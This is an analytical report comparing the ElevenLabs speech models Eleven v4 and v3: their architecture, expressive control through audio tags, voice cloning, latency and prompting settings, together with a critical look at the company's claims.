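# Eleven v4 compared with Eleven v3: architecture, expressive control and speech quality

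## Background: expressive speech synthesis and the path from v3 to v4

Eleven v4 is a text-to-speech model from ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski founded in 2022. The company released it on 28 September 2026, along with a faster variant, Eleven v4 Turbo. Its predecessor, Eleven v3, first came out as a test version in June 2025. ElevenLabs says v4 has an entirely new architecture and follows directions about emotion and delivery more accurately than earlier models.

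Neither statement means quite the same as "v4 sounds better". A model can produce a beautiful voice but speak a line at full volume when the user marked it as a whisper, or it can whisper when asked but sound robotic. If v4 does improve on v3 in either respect, the cause could be a new design, more training data or longer tuning.

### Why one sentence has many correct readings

Spelling determines the words of a sentence and most of its consonants and vowels, but not its pitch, rhythm, stress or pauses. These features are called prosody, and they carry much of the emotion in speech.

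*Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) uses the example line "I need you to stay calm". A doctor might say it gently to a frightened patient, probably in a low, slow voice and perhaps with a small pause before "calm". A character in a game might shout it to his squad before a battle, probably in one breath with the stress on "need". Both readings are correct. A model that receives only the line lacks the information to choose between them, and a cautious reading halfway between would fit neither scene.

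The surrounding text, such as the previous paragraph of a novel or a caller's last remark, sometimes supplies the missing information. Otherwise the user can add it with an audio tag or a direction prompt. An audio tag is an instruction in square brackets within the text, such as [whispers] or [laughs], which the model performs instead of reading aloud. A direction prompt describes in plain language how a line should come across.

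All this makes expressive speech awkward to test. A tester can mark some faults in synthetic speech as plain errors. Reeve's *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available* describes an ElevenLabs model that read the sports score "102-98" as "one hundred two minus ninety-eight", and a German phone number that came out as a figure in the millions. But a line like "I need you to stay calm" has no single correct delivery. A tester can ask listeners which version they prefer, or whether the delivery matched the direction, and the two answers may well differ.

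Voice cloning, which means making a model speak in a particular person's voice from a recording, adds a further difficulty. A whisper or a shout changes some of the qualities by which listeners recognise a person, so the model has to change the delivery while preserving the speaker's identity. ElevenLabs offers two kinds of clone. An instant clone needs only a short sample, which for v4 is ten seconds according to *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026), an article on the Turkish technology site Webrazzi. A professional clone requires fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on recordings of the one speaker. Customers who don't need a specific person's voice can choose from more than 10,000 in ElevenLabs' library or generate a new one from a written description.

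Latency is the delay between sending the text and getting the audio back. An audiobook producer can wait for the audio, but on a phone call a late answer sounds like hesitation or a dead line. Companies that build voice agents (programs that hold spoken conversations with customers) have therefore often accepted a flatter voice to get a faster one.

The median latencies in ElevenLabs' *Models*, the documentation page for its current range, exclude delays from the customer's own software and the network. In October 2025 ElevenLabs gave a latency of about 75 milliseconds for its fast model, Flash v2.5, but it now gives about 100, so figures published in different years are hard to compare.

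### Eleven v3, from alpha to general release

By 2025 ElevenLabs had Multilingual v2 for natural-sounding narration and Flash v2.5 for speed. In its June 2025 announcement, *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)*, the company said that customers in film, games and education found the sound quality good enough but had trouble getting exaggerated emotion, interruptions and believable back-and-forth between speakers.

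Eleven v3 added expressive control mainly through audio tags, which users could stack, as in [happily][shouts]. It also added a dialogue mode, in which the user supplies a list of turns, each with a speaker and a text, and the model returns a single recording in which the speakers may overlap. Previously, users had to generate each line separately and join the recordings, so no line reacted to the one before it. Digital Terminal's *ElevenLabs Unveils Eleven v3 (Alpha) Text to Speech Model* reported that the number of languages also rose from 33 to more than 70, which by the company's estimate increased its coverage from 60% to 90% of the world's population.

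ElevenLabs said the v3 alpha needed more prompt engineering than earlier models, which in practice means rewording the text and its tags and regenerating until a take comes out right. A tag's effect depended on the voice and the context. Professional voice clones could sound worse than on older models, so the company advised customers who wanted v3's features to use an instant clone or a designed voice for the time being. It also told customers not to use v3 for live conversation, citing reliability and latency, and to use the v2.5 Turbo and Flash models instead.

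Inworld's *ElevenLabs v3 Is Now GA. Here's What Developers Should Know* (2026) quotes ElevenLabs' explanation, from its documentation, that v3 is slow because it combines a larger model with a higher-fidelity voice codec, a combination that "takes longer to run". The codec converts between sound and the compact code in which the model works. Inworld sells a competing product and has reason to emphasize v3's slowness, but the explanation it quotes fits the warning in the alpha announcement.

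At first v3 ran only on ElevenLabs' website. The company opened it to developers through its API on 20 August 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2025). *Eleven v3 (alpha), now available in the API* specifies that dialogue mode was released to all developers the same day, with no cap on the number of speakers. In October 2025 v3 still accepted only 3,000 characters at a time, perhaps three or four minutes of speech, while Multilingual v2 accepted 10,000 and was labelled "most stable on long-form generations". ElevenLabs has since raised v3's limit to 5,000.

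Eleven v3 left alpha and became generally available on 2 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *Eleven v3 Latest Release*, which cites ElevenLabs' Twitter account. Inworld gives 14 March, which is hard to reconcile with that announcement. Reeve reports that users preferred the new version to the alpha 72% of the time, and lists this result under stability. Reeve also reports that the error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.9% on an internal benchmark of numbers, symbols and special notation, covering 27 categories in eight languages. Errors dropped from 45.6% to 0.6% on chemical formulas and from 16.9% to 0.6% on phone numbers, but the error rate for geographic coordinates was still 17.5%.

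These are large gains, but they provide little evidence about expression. The benchmark covers errors that can be checked against a correct answer. The 72% figure compares v3 only with its own test version, and Reeve doesn't give the number of listeners or the instructions they received. The announcement also doesn't report how often a tag such as [whispers] produced a whisper. Users had to work around unreliable tags by generating repeated takes, and nobody outside the company could tell from the published figures how much the general release had fixed this problem.

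### Eleven v3 Conversational

ElevenLabs soon ended the ban on live conversation by launching Expressive Mode for its voice-agent platform on 10 February 2026 (Anderson, 2026, *ElevenLabs Launches Expressive Mode for AI Voice Agents After $500M Raise*). Expressive Mode used Eleven v3 Conversational, a new model built on v3 and optimised for real-time dialogue. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Expressive Mode for ElevenAgents* says the model tracks the conversation across turns, so an agent can sound calmer with a worried caller and more direct when speed matters. Developers could steer it with a list of up to 20 suggested tags, each with a note on when to use it, according to a changelog entry from the same week, ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents, ElevenCreative and ElevenAPI*.

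Expressive Mode also added a new turn-taking system. It uses live signals from the company's speech-recognition model to infer emotion from the way a caller talks and to decide whether the agent should speak, pause or wait. ElevenLabs gives the example of a caller who suddenly speeds up, gets louder and repeats himself, which is often a sign of panic. An agent that stops interrupting such a caller will seem more sympathetic even if its voice hasn't changed, so customer reports about Expressive Mode can't show how good the speech model was by itself.

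When v4 Turbo arrived in September, ElevenLabs had been selling v3 Conversational, an expressive model for live calls, for more than seven months. The company now lists that model's median latency as about 165 milliseconds. This makes v3 Conversational a closer predecessor to v4 Turbo than the v3 alpha, which could not hold a live conversation. Comparing v4 Turbo with the alpha makes the step look bigger than it was.

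### The preview in Warsaw

ElevenLabs first played v4 in public at its summit in Warsaw. The invitation, ElevenLabs' *Warsaw Homecoming*, gives the date as 1 June 2026 and the venue as the Teatr Wielki; the fullest account of the event, XYZ's *ElevenLabs wants AI to sound human*, is missing the date. The company expected about 2,500 people, according to ElevenLabs' *Homecoming*, a post published that day. Staniszewski, who gave the keynote, and Dabkowski both grew up in Warsaw's suburbs.

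Staniszewski presented the recordings as an exclusive preview of an unreleased model. The audience heard a dialogue about Warsaw in which the voices changed accent, whispered, expressed emotion and even sang. According to XYZ, he promised voices "at a completely new level" that users could control, and with which they could evoke emotions "that were previously out of reach". He also promised that quality would keep improving, from whispering to singing.

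The listed abilities were familiar from the launch of v3 a year earlier. In the press release for the v3 alpha, Staniszewski said that users could prompt the model to whisper, laugh, change accents "or even sing". The release also described v3 as "built on a new architecture", a phrase the company reused for v4 with "entirely" added. The Warsaw preview therefore showed no new kind of ability. Any progress it showed was in how well and how reliably the model did things that v3 could already do some of the time, and a few samples that the company chose for a keynote are weak evidence of reliability. XYZ mentions no v3 recording of the same dialogue for comparison.

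Staniszewski made a commercial argument for expressive speech, telling the audience that people will not trust an intelligent system with a robotic voice. He wants voice to become the usual way to use software in customer service, healthcare, education and tourism, and he showed a travel assistant that planned a day in Warsaw. He also presented D2, a separate dubbing system that uses an actor's original recording as well as the transcript to carry the emotion into another language. A text-to-speech model like v4 has to infer the delivery from the text because it has no recorded performance to copy.

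### The limits that v4 was expected to remove

XYZ's account of the keynote gives no release date and doesn't list v3's faults. Reasonable expectations for v4 have to be inferred from the limits ElevenLabs had admitted in v3 and the claims it made at the September release.

For anyone directing a performance, the most obvious drawback of v3 was the need for repeated takes. Staniszewski and Dabkowski claim that v4 follows audio tags and direction prompts more accurately than earlier models, "so the delivery you describe is what you get". If that is true, users should need fewer attempts per line.

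ElevenLabs says customers had to choose between fast agents and expressive ones, and that many settled for competent but monotone speech. v4 Turbo is meant to remove that trade-off, but v3 Conversational was already on sale and had made it much less stark than the company suggests. By the company's current figures, latency falls from about 165 milliseconds with v3 Conversational to about 100 with v4 Turbo, which makes an expressive model about as fast as Flash v2.5.

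Cloning was a known weakness of the v3 alpha, and ElevenLabs announced a new method of capturing a speaker's identity for v4. The company did not open fine-tuning of professional clones for v4 to every customer workspace until some weeks after the release. In the meantime, v4 users who had a professional clone could use its instant version, much as the company had advised users of the v3 alpha to choose instant clones.

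One fault in v3 became known mainly because ElevenLabs claimed to have fixed it in v4. A voice speaking a foreign language can start with a native accent and drift back toward the speaker's own as the recording goes on. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that in v4 the voice "no longer drifts back toward its source accent", but ElevenLabs had not listed this drift among the limits of the v3 alpha. They also claim that v4 produces speakers who respond to one another rather than "stitching together isolated lines", although the company had already advertised cohesive conversation for v3. Companies often disclose an older model's faults this way when they launch a new one, which is a reason to treat the stated limits of any current model, including v4, as a minimum.

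### What Eleven v4 and Eleven v4 Turbo are for

ElevenLabs recommends v4 for content made in advance: character voices for games and animation, emotional dialogue, audiobooks, and projects that switch between languages. It recommends v4 Turbo for live conversation with support agents, AI assistants and interactive characters. Developers send v4 a complete script through the multi-speaker dialogue interface introduced with v3. They use v4 Turbo over a connection that stays open during the conversation.

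The current range, with the older models that many customers still use, looks like this in the documentation from ElevenLabs:

| Model | Languages | Character limit | Median latency | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | 90+ | 10,000 | not given | Narration, characters, dialogue |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | 90+ | not given | about 100 ms | Live agents and assistants |
| Eleven v3 | 70+ | 5,000 | not given | Dramatic performance, dialogue |
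| Eleven v3 Conversational | 70+ | not given | about 165 ms | Expressive live speech |
| Multilingual v2 | 29 | 10,000 | not given | Stable long narration |
| Flash v2.5 | 32 | 40,000 | about 100 ms | Fast, cheap speech |

The language list for v4 is longer than the one for v3. It adds Amharic and Lao but no longer includes Irish and Chichewa. ElevenLabs introduces both lists with "including", so v4 may still support both missing languages, but a customer who works in Irish would want to check before switching.

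ElevenLabs now calls v3 its previous generation but has not withdrawn it. v3 Conversational was still handling calls in November 2026, when the company changed its fallback order. If that model fails during a call, the agent now switches to v4 Turbo, then to v4, then to Flash. Expressive Mode now runs on v4 Turbo, according to ElevenLabs' *Expressive mode*.

Two days after the release, ElevenLabs (2026) put the share of its revenue that comes from enterprise customers at 55% and credited conversational agents with much of its growth. Soon afterwards it made v4 Turbo the default voice model for new agents, replacing Flash v2, a fast English-only model. In Studio, the company's editor for audiobooks and other long projects, v4 replaced Multilingual v2 as the recommended model. Despite its range, Eleven v3 had held neither position.

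## What ElevenLabs has disclosed about the new architecture

ElevenLabs has published no technical report on v4 and has not disclosed the type of network, its size, the training data or the computing power used. The launch post and documentation contain a few sentences about the architecture, and the founders have made some remarks about it. Older interviews and guides describe earlier models.

### What the company has said about v4

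In their launch post, Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 has "an entirely new architecture" and that v4 Turbo "brings that same technology" to uses where delay matters, but they don't describe the architecture. The closest they come to a technical detail is "a new method for capturing speakers' identities", which they say keeps a voice consistent through audiobooks, ads and agent conversations. They also say that v4 uses the context of a whole scene when it generates dialogue, and that its audio is cleaner than before.

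Dabkowski has also mentioned a new post-training stack and an unnamed research discovery. Post-training is further training after the main run, often on good examples or on listeners' preferences. If ElevenLabs changed its post-training as well as the architecture, v4 differs from v3 in at least two ways, and ElevenLabs mentioned only one in its launch post.

The documentation suggests that ElevenLabs may have designed v4 around whole scenes. v4 accepts twice as much text at once as v3, and ElevenLabs lists only the dialogue interface for v4, while v3 also takes ordinary text-to-speech requests. This is weak evidence, because the older Multilingual v2 has the same text limit as v4, and v3 already had the dialogue interface.

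ElevenLabs had used almost the same phrase for v3. In that press release, carried by Digital Terminal, Staniszewski also spoke of "an entirely new paradigm". Both announcements could be true, since a company can replace its design twice in sixteen months, but "new architecture" can also mean a fairly modest change. In Microsoft's *Azure AI milestone*, which, unlike the ElevenLabs announcements, explains what changed, it meant that one stage of an older system called Uni-TTSv4 now combined two kinds of network block, one suited to patterns across a whole sentence and one to patterns between neighbouring sounds.

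ElevenLabs said v3 was slow because of its larger model and its codec. It has made no comparable statement about v4, and outsiders don't know whether v4 is larger or smaller than v3.

### What Staniszewski has said about earlier models

The most detailed public account of how ElevenLabs builds its models is *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, a 2025 interview by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company. Staniszewski said the three ingredients of a speech model are computing power, data and architecture. He said speech models are smaller than text models and need less computing power, which let ElevenLabs compete with much richer laboratories through better data and architecture.

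He spent much of the answer on data, explaining that high-quality recordings are scarce and often lack an accurate transcript. Almost none come with a description of how the speaker said the words, such as the emotion or non-verbal sounds. ElevenLabs therefore built its own speech-recognition pipeline and employed people to label recordings by hand. Voice coaches train these labellers to recognise emotions and then review their work. Sequoia Capital reports in its written summary of the interview that the company considered data quality and labelling more defensible than architecture alone. The launch puts the architecture first, which is somewhat at odds with that view.

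Staniszewski said the model predicts the next sounds, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. The right sound can depend on later words. For example, "What a wonderful day" would normally sound cheerful, but not if the next words are "I said sarcastically", so the model needs the later text before it speaks the line.

The model takes the voice as a separate input and combines it with the text. ElevenLabs did not program in features such as sex or age; the model learned which characteristics to encode. In April 2026, Staniszewski similarly said that accent and emotion emerge from training and are not hard-coded, according to a written summary of Cheeky Pint's *The world of voice AI, with Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs* (2026). That was five months before the release of v4, and the summary doesn't tie the description to a particular model.

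If v4 still works this way, the new method for capturing identities probably changes how the model learns a voice description and is unlikely to return to hand-picked features.

### How speech models turn text into audio

Published research on other systems shows what a redesign can alter. What follows explains the field and does not describe v4.

*Neural text to speech (TTS) explained*, an ElevenLabs guide by Limebear, describes older neural systems as working in three stages. Text analysis expands numbers and abbreviations and converts the words into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. An acoustic model then predicts a spectrogram, a map of the sound's frequencies over time, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. Newer systems use a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to go from text to audio in one process, and they can use the whole passage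 to decide how a line should sound. The guide gives Eleven v3 as its example of a model that adapts to context in this way, so the use of wider context did not begin with v4.

"One process" still has parts, and a company can replace any of them.

Digital speech commonly has 24,000 samples per second, so ten seconds contain 240,000 samples. Predicting them one at a time is slow and tends to produce noise. *Neural audio codecs*, from the research lab Kyutai, describes codecs as the standard solution. A codec uses one network to compress the sound and another to rebuild it.

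EnCodec, an open codec from Meta, can describe each second of speech with 75 frames of eight codes each. The first code in a frame gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects some of the error that remains. Ten seconds of speech take 6,000 codes, or tokens, instead of 240,000 samples. Other systems use continuous features, which are lists of ordinary numbers rather than choices from a fixed set. These avoid some rounding, but without a fixed set of options, a language model can't simply assign a probability to each one.

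The choice of codec limits what the rest of the model can reproduce. If the codec discards the breathiness of a whisper, the rest of the model can at best generate a plausible replacement. A better codec alone could explain the cleaner sound that ElevenLabs claims for v4.

A network similar to a language model produces tokens from left to right. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text, the voice and the tokens so far, then picks one partly at random. The same line can therefore come out differently on each attempt. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, mistakes can also build up. A slightly rushed phrase makes the next one more likely to be rushed, and a voice can drift over several minutes.

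Diffusion and flow matching work differently. The network starts with random noise and turns it into speech in a number of small steps. In the simplest form of flow matching, the training procedure mixes noise and real speech in a proportion *t*:

x(t) = (1 − t) × noise + t × speech

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the direction from noise to speech. To generate new audio, it starts at t = 0 and follows its predicted directions to t = 1. Because it refines a whole segment at once, errors don't accumulate from word to word within the segment. But it needs several passes before any sound is ready, and that delay is inconvenient on a phone call.

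Many systems combine the two approaches. Tortoise, an open-source model that Staniszewski recalls as impressive but unstable, generates speech tokens with a transformer and converts them to a spectrogram by diffusion. MiniMax-Speech, which the Chinese company MiniMax described in a 2025 paper, also generates tokens with a transformer, then uses flow matching to produce continuous features. A developer could replace either stage of such a system, or only the codec, and accurately call the result a new architecture.

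The simplest way to clone a voice is to place a sample of it before the new text, as if it were the start of the same recording, and let the model continue. The model will copy the voice, but it may also copy the room's acoustics, the mood and the accent. The alternative is a speaker encoder, a network that compresses the sample into a speaker representation, which is a list of numbers that describes the voice but not the words spoken.

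Earlier systems often used an encoder already trained to tell speakers apart. MiniMax trained its encoder together with the speech generator, so the encoder learned features useful for generating speech. The encoder needs no transcript of the voice sample. MiniMax-Speech can use the encoder alone or add a sample with its transcript to match the original voice more closely.

ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* explains two kinds of clone in similar terms, without naming a model. An instant clone uses the recording to guide the model as it generates speech, without changing the model's weights as a professional clone does. The company warns that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when the user asks for strong emotion, because the recording has no examples of that person sounding angry or afraid.

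**Post-training.** A model that has learned from a huge, mixed collection of recordings can produce many deliveries of a line, including dull ones. Post-training makes some of them more likely. In a common method, the model generates two takes, listeners choose one, and a second network learns to give each take a score that predicts these choices. If the scores are r(A) and r(B), the usual formula is:

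probability that listeners prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Further training then makes the speech model more likely to produce takes with high scores. Developers can also reward a model automatically, for instance when a speech recogniser transcribes its words correctly or an emotion classifier detects the requested emotion.

ElevenLabs has not disclosed whether it trained the model on listener preferences or, if it did, what question it asked listeners. The choice of question would matter a great deal. If listeners chose the take they liked best, the model may have learned a warm, lively delivery that suits most short clips but that it also uses when asked to sound bored. Choosing the take that best matched the direction should make the model follow directions more closely, though its speech might be less appealing.

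### More accurate emotion and delivery

Any of these parts could have improved v4's emotional range. A codec that preserves more of the voice would reproduce a sob or a whisper better, and a larger network might make better use of the surrounding text. But data and post-training are at least as plausible as explanations. A model learns what [whispers] means from recordings labelled as whispers, and ElevenLabs has been paying people to do this sort of labelling for years. If it had far more labelled speech by 2026, v4 would probably follow tags better even with the old architecture.

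A speech system can gain new control over emotion without a new architecture. MiniMax, for example, added emotion control to MiniMax-Speech by training small sets of extra weights and leaving the base model unchanged.

Scene context is slightly more likely to reflect a change in design, since a model can only react to an earlier speaker if that speaker's words or sounds are among its inputs. But v3's dialogue mode already took all the turns together. v4 could have a longer usable memory, or ElevenLabs could have trained it on more real conversations. During live calls, v4 Turbo may start speaking before the agent's language model has finished writing the sentence, so it can't adjust its delivery to the unwritten words, whatever its architecture.

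### A stable identity

Staniszewski and Dabkowski link only one gain, voice identity, to a particular component. Their explanation makes sense, because if the model receives a good speaker representation at every step, it has a fixed reference to return to after a shout or a long chapter. In a model that relies mainly on the audio it has just produced, small changes can add up until the voice sounds like someone else's. Limebear advises buyers to check for this loss of similarity over longer passages.

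Longer training examples would also help, because a model trained only on twenty-second clips has never been trained to keep a voice steady for ten minutes. Post-training could penalise drift directly by comparing the end of each generated recording with the sample. ElevenLabs now promises "reliable speaker preservation across long text generations", a result that any of the three methods could produce.

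### A native accent in a new language

ElevenLabs says that a voice recorded in one language can speak any other with a native accent while the speaker remains recognisable. This is hard because accent is part of how people recognise a voice. ElevenLabs lists accent, along with timbre and cadence, among the characteristics that cloning captures. For a Polish speaker's clone to sound native in Spanish, the model has to keep the timbre and drop the Polish accent.

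A speaker encoder can help if it separates timbre from accent. It can learn to do this from recordings of bilingual people, whose timbre stays much the same across languages while their pronunciation changes. An encoder that needs no transcript also suits the task, since the generator doesn't have to continue a Polish recording in Spanish. Any traces of the old accent left in the representation would influence every step of the generation, which could explain the drift that ElevenLabs says it has fixed.

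More ordinary explanations are possible. Training on more Spanish recordings could help the model learn native pronunciation. Developers can also send a language code with the text, so the model doesn't have to infer the language from a short line. Rewarding native pronunciation during post-training might be enough by itself. The gains may also vary considerably across the more than 90 languages, for example between Spanish and Luganda, depending on how much speech ElevenLabs has for each.

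Some customers will not want the change. A producer may have chosen an actor for their French accent in English, and for that producer, a model that removes the accent loses part of the actor's identity.

### Cloning from about ten seconds of audio

*Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes* (Rakt, 2026) gives the same ten-second minimum for v4 as Webrazzi. This stated minimum is much lower than those on an older ElevenLabs product page, which called for one to five minutes of audio for an instant clone and at least 30 minutes for a professional one.

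Research systems have cloned voices from about three seconds of speech for several years, so cloning from a short sample is not new. The minimum sample length is also a poor guide to quality, because a company can lower it whenever it judges the results good enough to sell.

A ten-second voice sample holds perhaps 25 words, spoken in one mood and one room. It won't contain every sound of the language, let alone a laugh or a shout. The model has to infer the rest from the speakers it was trained on, and it will do this better for a voice that resembles many of them. A new encoder could extract more from the sample, or training on a greater variety of speakers could improve the inferences with the same encoder. Either way, the resulting voice may be convincing but laugh in a way the real person never does, and a listener who doesn't know the person couldn't tell.

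### Why outsiders cannot isolate the architecture

To find out what the architecture contributes, a researcher would change only the architecture. ElevenLabs could train v3's design with v4's data, computing power and post-training, then compare the result with v4. Testing every combination of old and new architecture, data, computing power and post-training would require sixteen models. That is expensive, so laboratories usually test a few combinations on smaller models. Customers can use at most two of the sixteen, v3 and v4, which may differ in many ways.

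Alibaba's 2025 speech model, CosyVoice 3, shows how much can change in a single release. Its developers introduced a new way of turning speech into tokens and a new reward model for post-training, increased the training data from ten thousand hours to a million, and enlarged the network from 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. Someone who only listened to the old and new versions couldn't tell whether the new tokens were responsible for a difference, but the CosyVoice 3 report at least lists the changes.

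The history of v3 is another reason for caution. At the alpha launch, ElevenLabs promised that "further fine-tuning" would make the model more reliable and easier to control. By the general release, v3 was making far fewer errors on numbers and symbols. The company has not explained how, but the model kept its name and more training is the most likely cause. If so, v3 improved that much without a new architecture.

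ElevenLabs also plans to sell this kind of improvement. In *Building the interaction layer for AI*, Murphy (2026) reports that businesses will be able to fine-tune the company's voice models in the coming months, using data from their own live deployments to optimize for a target they choose, such as customer satisfaction. Staniszewski compared this to giving each company its own reinforcement-learning stack, a system for training a model with rewards. Two customers' v4 voices could then behave quite differently on the same architecture.

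Outsiders can still test the combined result by giving v3 and v4 the same ten-second sample and script, then comparing how closely each output resembles the speaker at the beginning and at the end. If v4's output is closer, customers have a good reason to switch. The improvement could come from the new method for capturing a speaker's identity, more speakers in the training data, or a reward for keeping the voice consistent.

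## How users direct the voice in v3 and v4

Most scripts written for Eleven v3 should work in v4 without changes. In both models, users direct the voice with words in square brackets, punctuation, the choice of voice and a few settings. The basic tags in ElevenLabs' current prompting guide, *Best practices*, match those in its 2025 guide, *Prompting Eleven v3 (alpha)*. The guides also share some sample scripts, including a dialogue in which two characters marvel at the new model's clarity, with "V3" changed to "v4".

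v4 does add a simpler way to specify pronunciation, a finer stability setting and a much higher limit on text. Otherwise, the difference lies in how well it carries out instructions that v3 already accepted. ElevenLabs rarely discusses v4 Turbo separately in its guide, so "probably" in the table marks an inference from what the company says about v4.

| Control | Eleven v3 | Eleven v4 | Change | v4 Turbo |
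|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio tags | Yes | Yes | Same syntax; improved, according to the company | Yes |
| Longer direction prompts | Accepted in brackets | Recommended in brackets | Improved, according to the company | Probably |
| Punctuation and capitals | Yes | Yes | Unchanged | Probably |
| Stability | Three positions | 0 to 100% | Improved | Yes |
| Similarity, style, speed | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | No clear change | No effect when streaming |
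| Clone strength | Not listed | Yes | New | Probably |
| Timed pauses | No | No | Removed before v4 | Probably not |
| Phonetic spelling (IPA) | Respelling instead | Yes, between slashes | Improved | Not stated |
| Sound effects | Yes | Yes | Unchanged | Probably |
| Multi-speaker dialogue | Yes | Yes | Same interface | Uses the live version |
| Characters per request | 5,000 | 100,000 | Raised | 100,000 |
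| Choice of voice | Must suit the delivery | Matters less | Improved, according to the company | Probably |

### Tags and longer directions

Users can write any instruction as a tag in brackets and place it where the delivery should change, as ElevenLabs' *Text to Dialogue* explains. Tags can describe an emotion, such as [sad], a way of speaking, such as [whispering], or a sound, such as [leaves rustling]. A tag like [auctioneer] or [wrestling match] sets the style of the whole performance.

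In the documented examples, a direction prompt is a longer audio tag, although Staniszewski and Dabkowski mention the two as if they were separate controls. The v4 guide includes [Low, steady voice, restrained urgency] and [Voice rising into firm resolve], while most tags in the 2025 guide were one or two words long.

The longer form is not strictly new, since an earlier version of ElevenLabs' *Text to Dialogue*, from when v3 was the only model it covered, already described tags as natural-language instructions. Runware's *Directing voice with audio tags*, an outside guide to v3, instead tells users to pick a keyword rather than describe the reading. ElevenLabs now encourages fuller descriptions and says v4 handles them with more nuance.

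Users can also describe the emotion in the script, for example with "she said excitedly". This influences the delivery, but the model also reads those words aloud. That suits a novel with a narrator, but in an advert someone has to cut them from the recording.

The ElevenLabs website has an Enhance button that uses a language model to add tags for people who don't want to write them. ElevenLabs publishes the model's instructions, which allow it to add capitals, ellipses, question marks and exclamation marks, but not to change any words or add sound effects. The model also chooses the emotions, so the user still has to check that they suit the text, for example whether "I guess you're right" should have a sigh.

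### Punctuation, pauses and pronunciation

Punctuation works the same way in both models. An ellipsis adds a pause and some weight, capitals add emphasis, and a dash at the end of a turn shows that the next speaker interrupts.

Users cannot specify the exact length of a pause in v3 or v4. They write [pause], [long pause], an ellipsis or a line break, and the model determines the length. Some older ElevenLabs models accept commands from Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), a standard way of marking up text for synthetic speech, which let users specify a pause of up to three seconds. In v3 and v4, users who need an exact length have to insert the pause in an audio editor.

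In *What are Audio Tags?*, Limebear suggests replacements for other SSML commands: [rushed] for faster speech, [drawn out] or [slowly] for slower speech, [excited] for a higher pitch, and [sorrowful] or [softly] for a lower one. These are rough substitutes. SSML can raise the pitch without making the speaker sound excited, and its commands enclose the words they affect, so the user can specify where the change ends.

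Control over pronunciation has improved more clearly. v4 accepts the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which has a symbol for each speech sound, between forward slashes in the text. Among older models, only Flash v2 accepts the more cumbersome SSML phoneme tags. For models without that support, ElevenLabs suggests respelling a difficult name as it sounds, such as "Cloffton" for Claughton. Users can save these replacements in a pronunciation dictionary, which works with both v3 and v4.

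ElevenLabs says IPA works more consistently in v4 than in earlier models, but results still vary with the voice and the phrase. It recommends testing important words and generating several takes where needed. Users also have to get the transcription right. English speakers normally stress the first syllable of "glucose", but the company's own example stresses the second, so a model that followed it exactly would mispronounce the word.

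### Voice settings

Stability controls how much the delivery varies. Low values allow a wider emotional range and more difference between takes, while high values can make the voice monotonous, according to ElevenLabs' *Get voice settings*.

The stability slider in the v3 alpha had three positions. Creative was the most expressive but was prone to hallucinations, which in speech models are usually words or noises that aren't in the script. Natural stayed closest to the original recording. Robust was the most consistent but responded less to directions, so ElevenLabs recommended the other two for anyone using tags.

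In November 2026 ElevenLabs opened the full stability range, from 0 to 100%, for v4 in Flows, one of its creative tools. Users can now choose values between the old positions, but the trade-off remains. jambonz's *ElevenLabs*, a developer guide to using ElevenLabs voices on its calling platform, says that lower stability makes both v3 and v4 follow tags more closely.

Similarity sets how closely the output matches the original voice. ElevenLabs mentions it as a way to control consistency in both generations. But jambonz reports that when v3, v4 or v4 Turbo streams audio while still generating it, stability has an effect and similarity, speed and style exaggeration do not.

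Other software can restrict the settings too. According to a reply in *AI Generated Audio*, a discussion on the forum of the e-learning company Articulate, stability is the only setting available for v3 in the company's tool. Another participant preferred the expressive v3 voices but badly missed being able to adjust the speed. Tags such as [slowly] are a poor replacement when narration needs to run 5% slower.

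In November, ElevenLabs also added a clone strength setting for agents and for professional clones on v4. It presumably controls how closely the model keeps to the cloned voice, in which case it would partly offset expressive directions.

### Choosing a voice

In 2025 ElevenLabs called the voice the most important parameter in v3. For example, a [whispering] tag was unlikely to work on a voice recorded shouting. The company advised users to record both neutral and dynamic speech for an instant clone, and it published a list of more than 22 voices that worked well.

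ElevenLabs relaxes this advice for v4, saying that a voice should be able to whisper or shout even if its training recordings contain no whispers or shouts, though the result may be less reliable. This is the most specific improvement in expressive control that the company documents, and it matters particularly for instant clones made from very short samples.

There is little evidence for it. ElevenLabs writes that "from early testing, it seems to work quite well" and recommends that users try it with their own voices. The same guide still includes the v3 advice that a meditative voice shouldn't shout and that a hyped one won't whisper convincingly. The company may have forgotten to update those lines, or the limitation may still be noticeable.

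### Sound effects, dialogue and input limits

Both models can generate applause, gunshots and other effects within the speech. The v4 launch post adds [light rain] and [phone buzzing] as examples, but v3 already accepted tags for background sounds.

Developers can also use a separate audio-effects option to make a dialogue sound as if it takes place in a café, in a large hall or over the phone. The earlier dialogue documentation doesn't mention this option, but the current page covers both v3 and v4, so it appears to be an addition to the service rather than an ability of v4. It applies to the whole conversation and is probably a safer choice for steady background noise than a tag in the middle of a line.

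The dialogue format is unchanged, and tags go inside the turn they should affect. ElevenLabs still warns that users may need several generations to get the result they want, and suggests developers let them choose between takes. Setting a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, makes repeated takes more alike but not identical.

v4 Turbo, like v3 Conversational, runs on a live version of the interface. According to jambonz, its live connection keeps the context of the conversation from one turn to the next, but an interruption by the caller restarts the connection and clears that context. An agent on this platform could therefore lose the thread of the conversation's tone just as a caller becomes impatient.

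*Swift SDK v4*, a recent changelog entry, reports that ElevenLabs raised the limit on ordinary text-to-speech requests for v4 and v4 Turbo from 10,000 to 100,000 characters, or about 100 minutes of audio. The company's overview of its models lists only the dialogue interface for v4, but the changelog and the code samples in the prompting guide show that v4 accepts these requests as well. This further weakens the inference that ElevenLabs designed v4 specifically around whole scenes.

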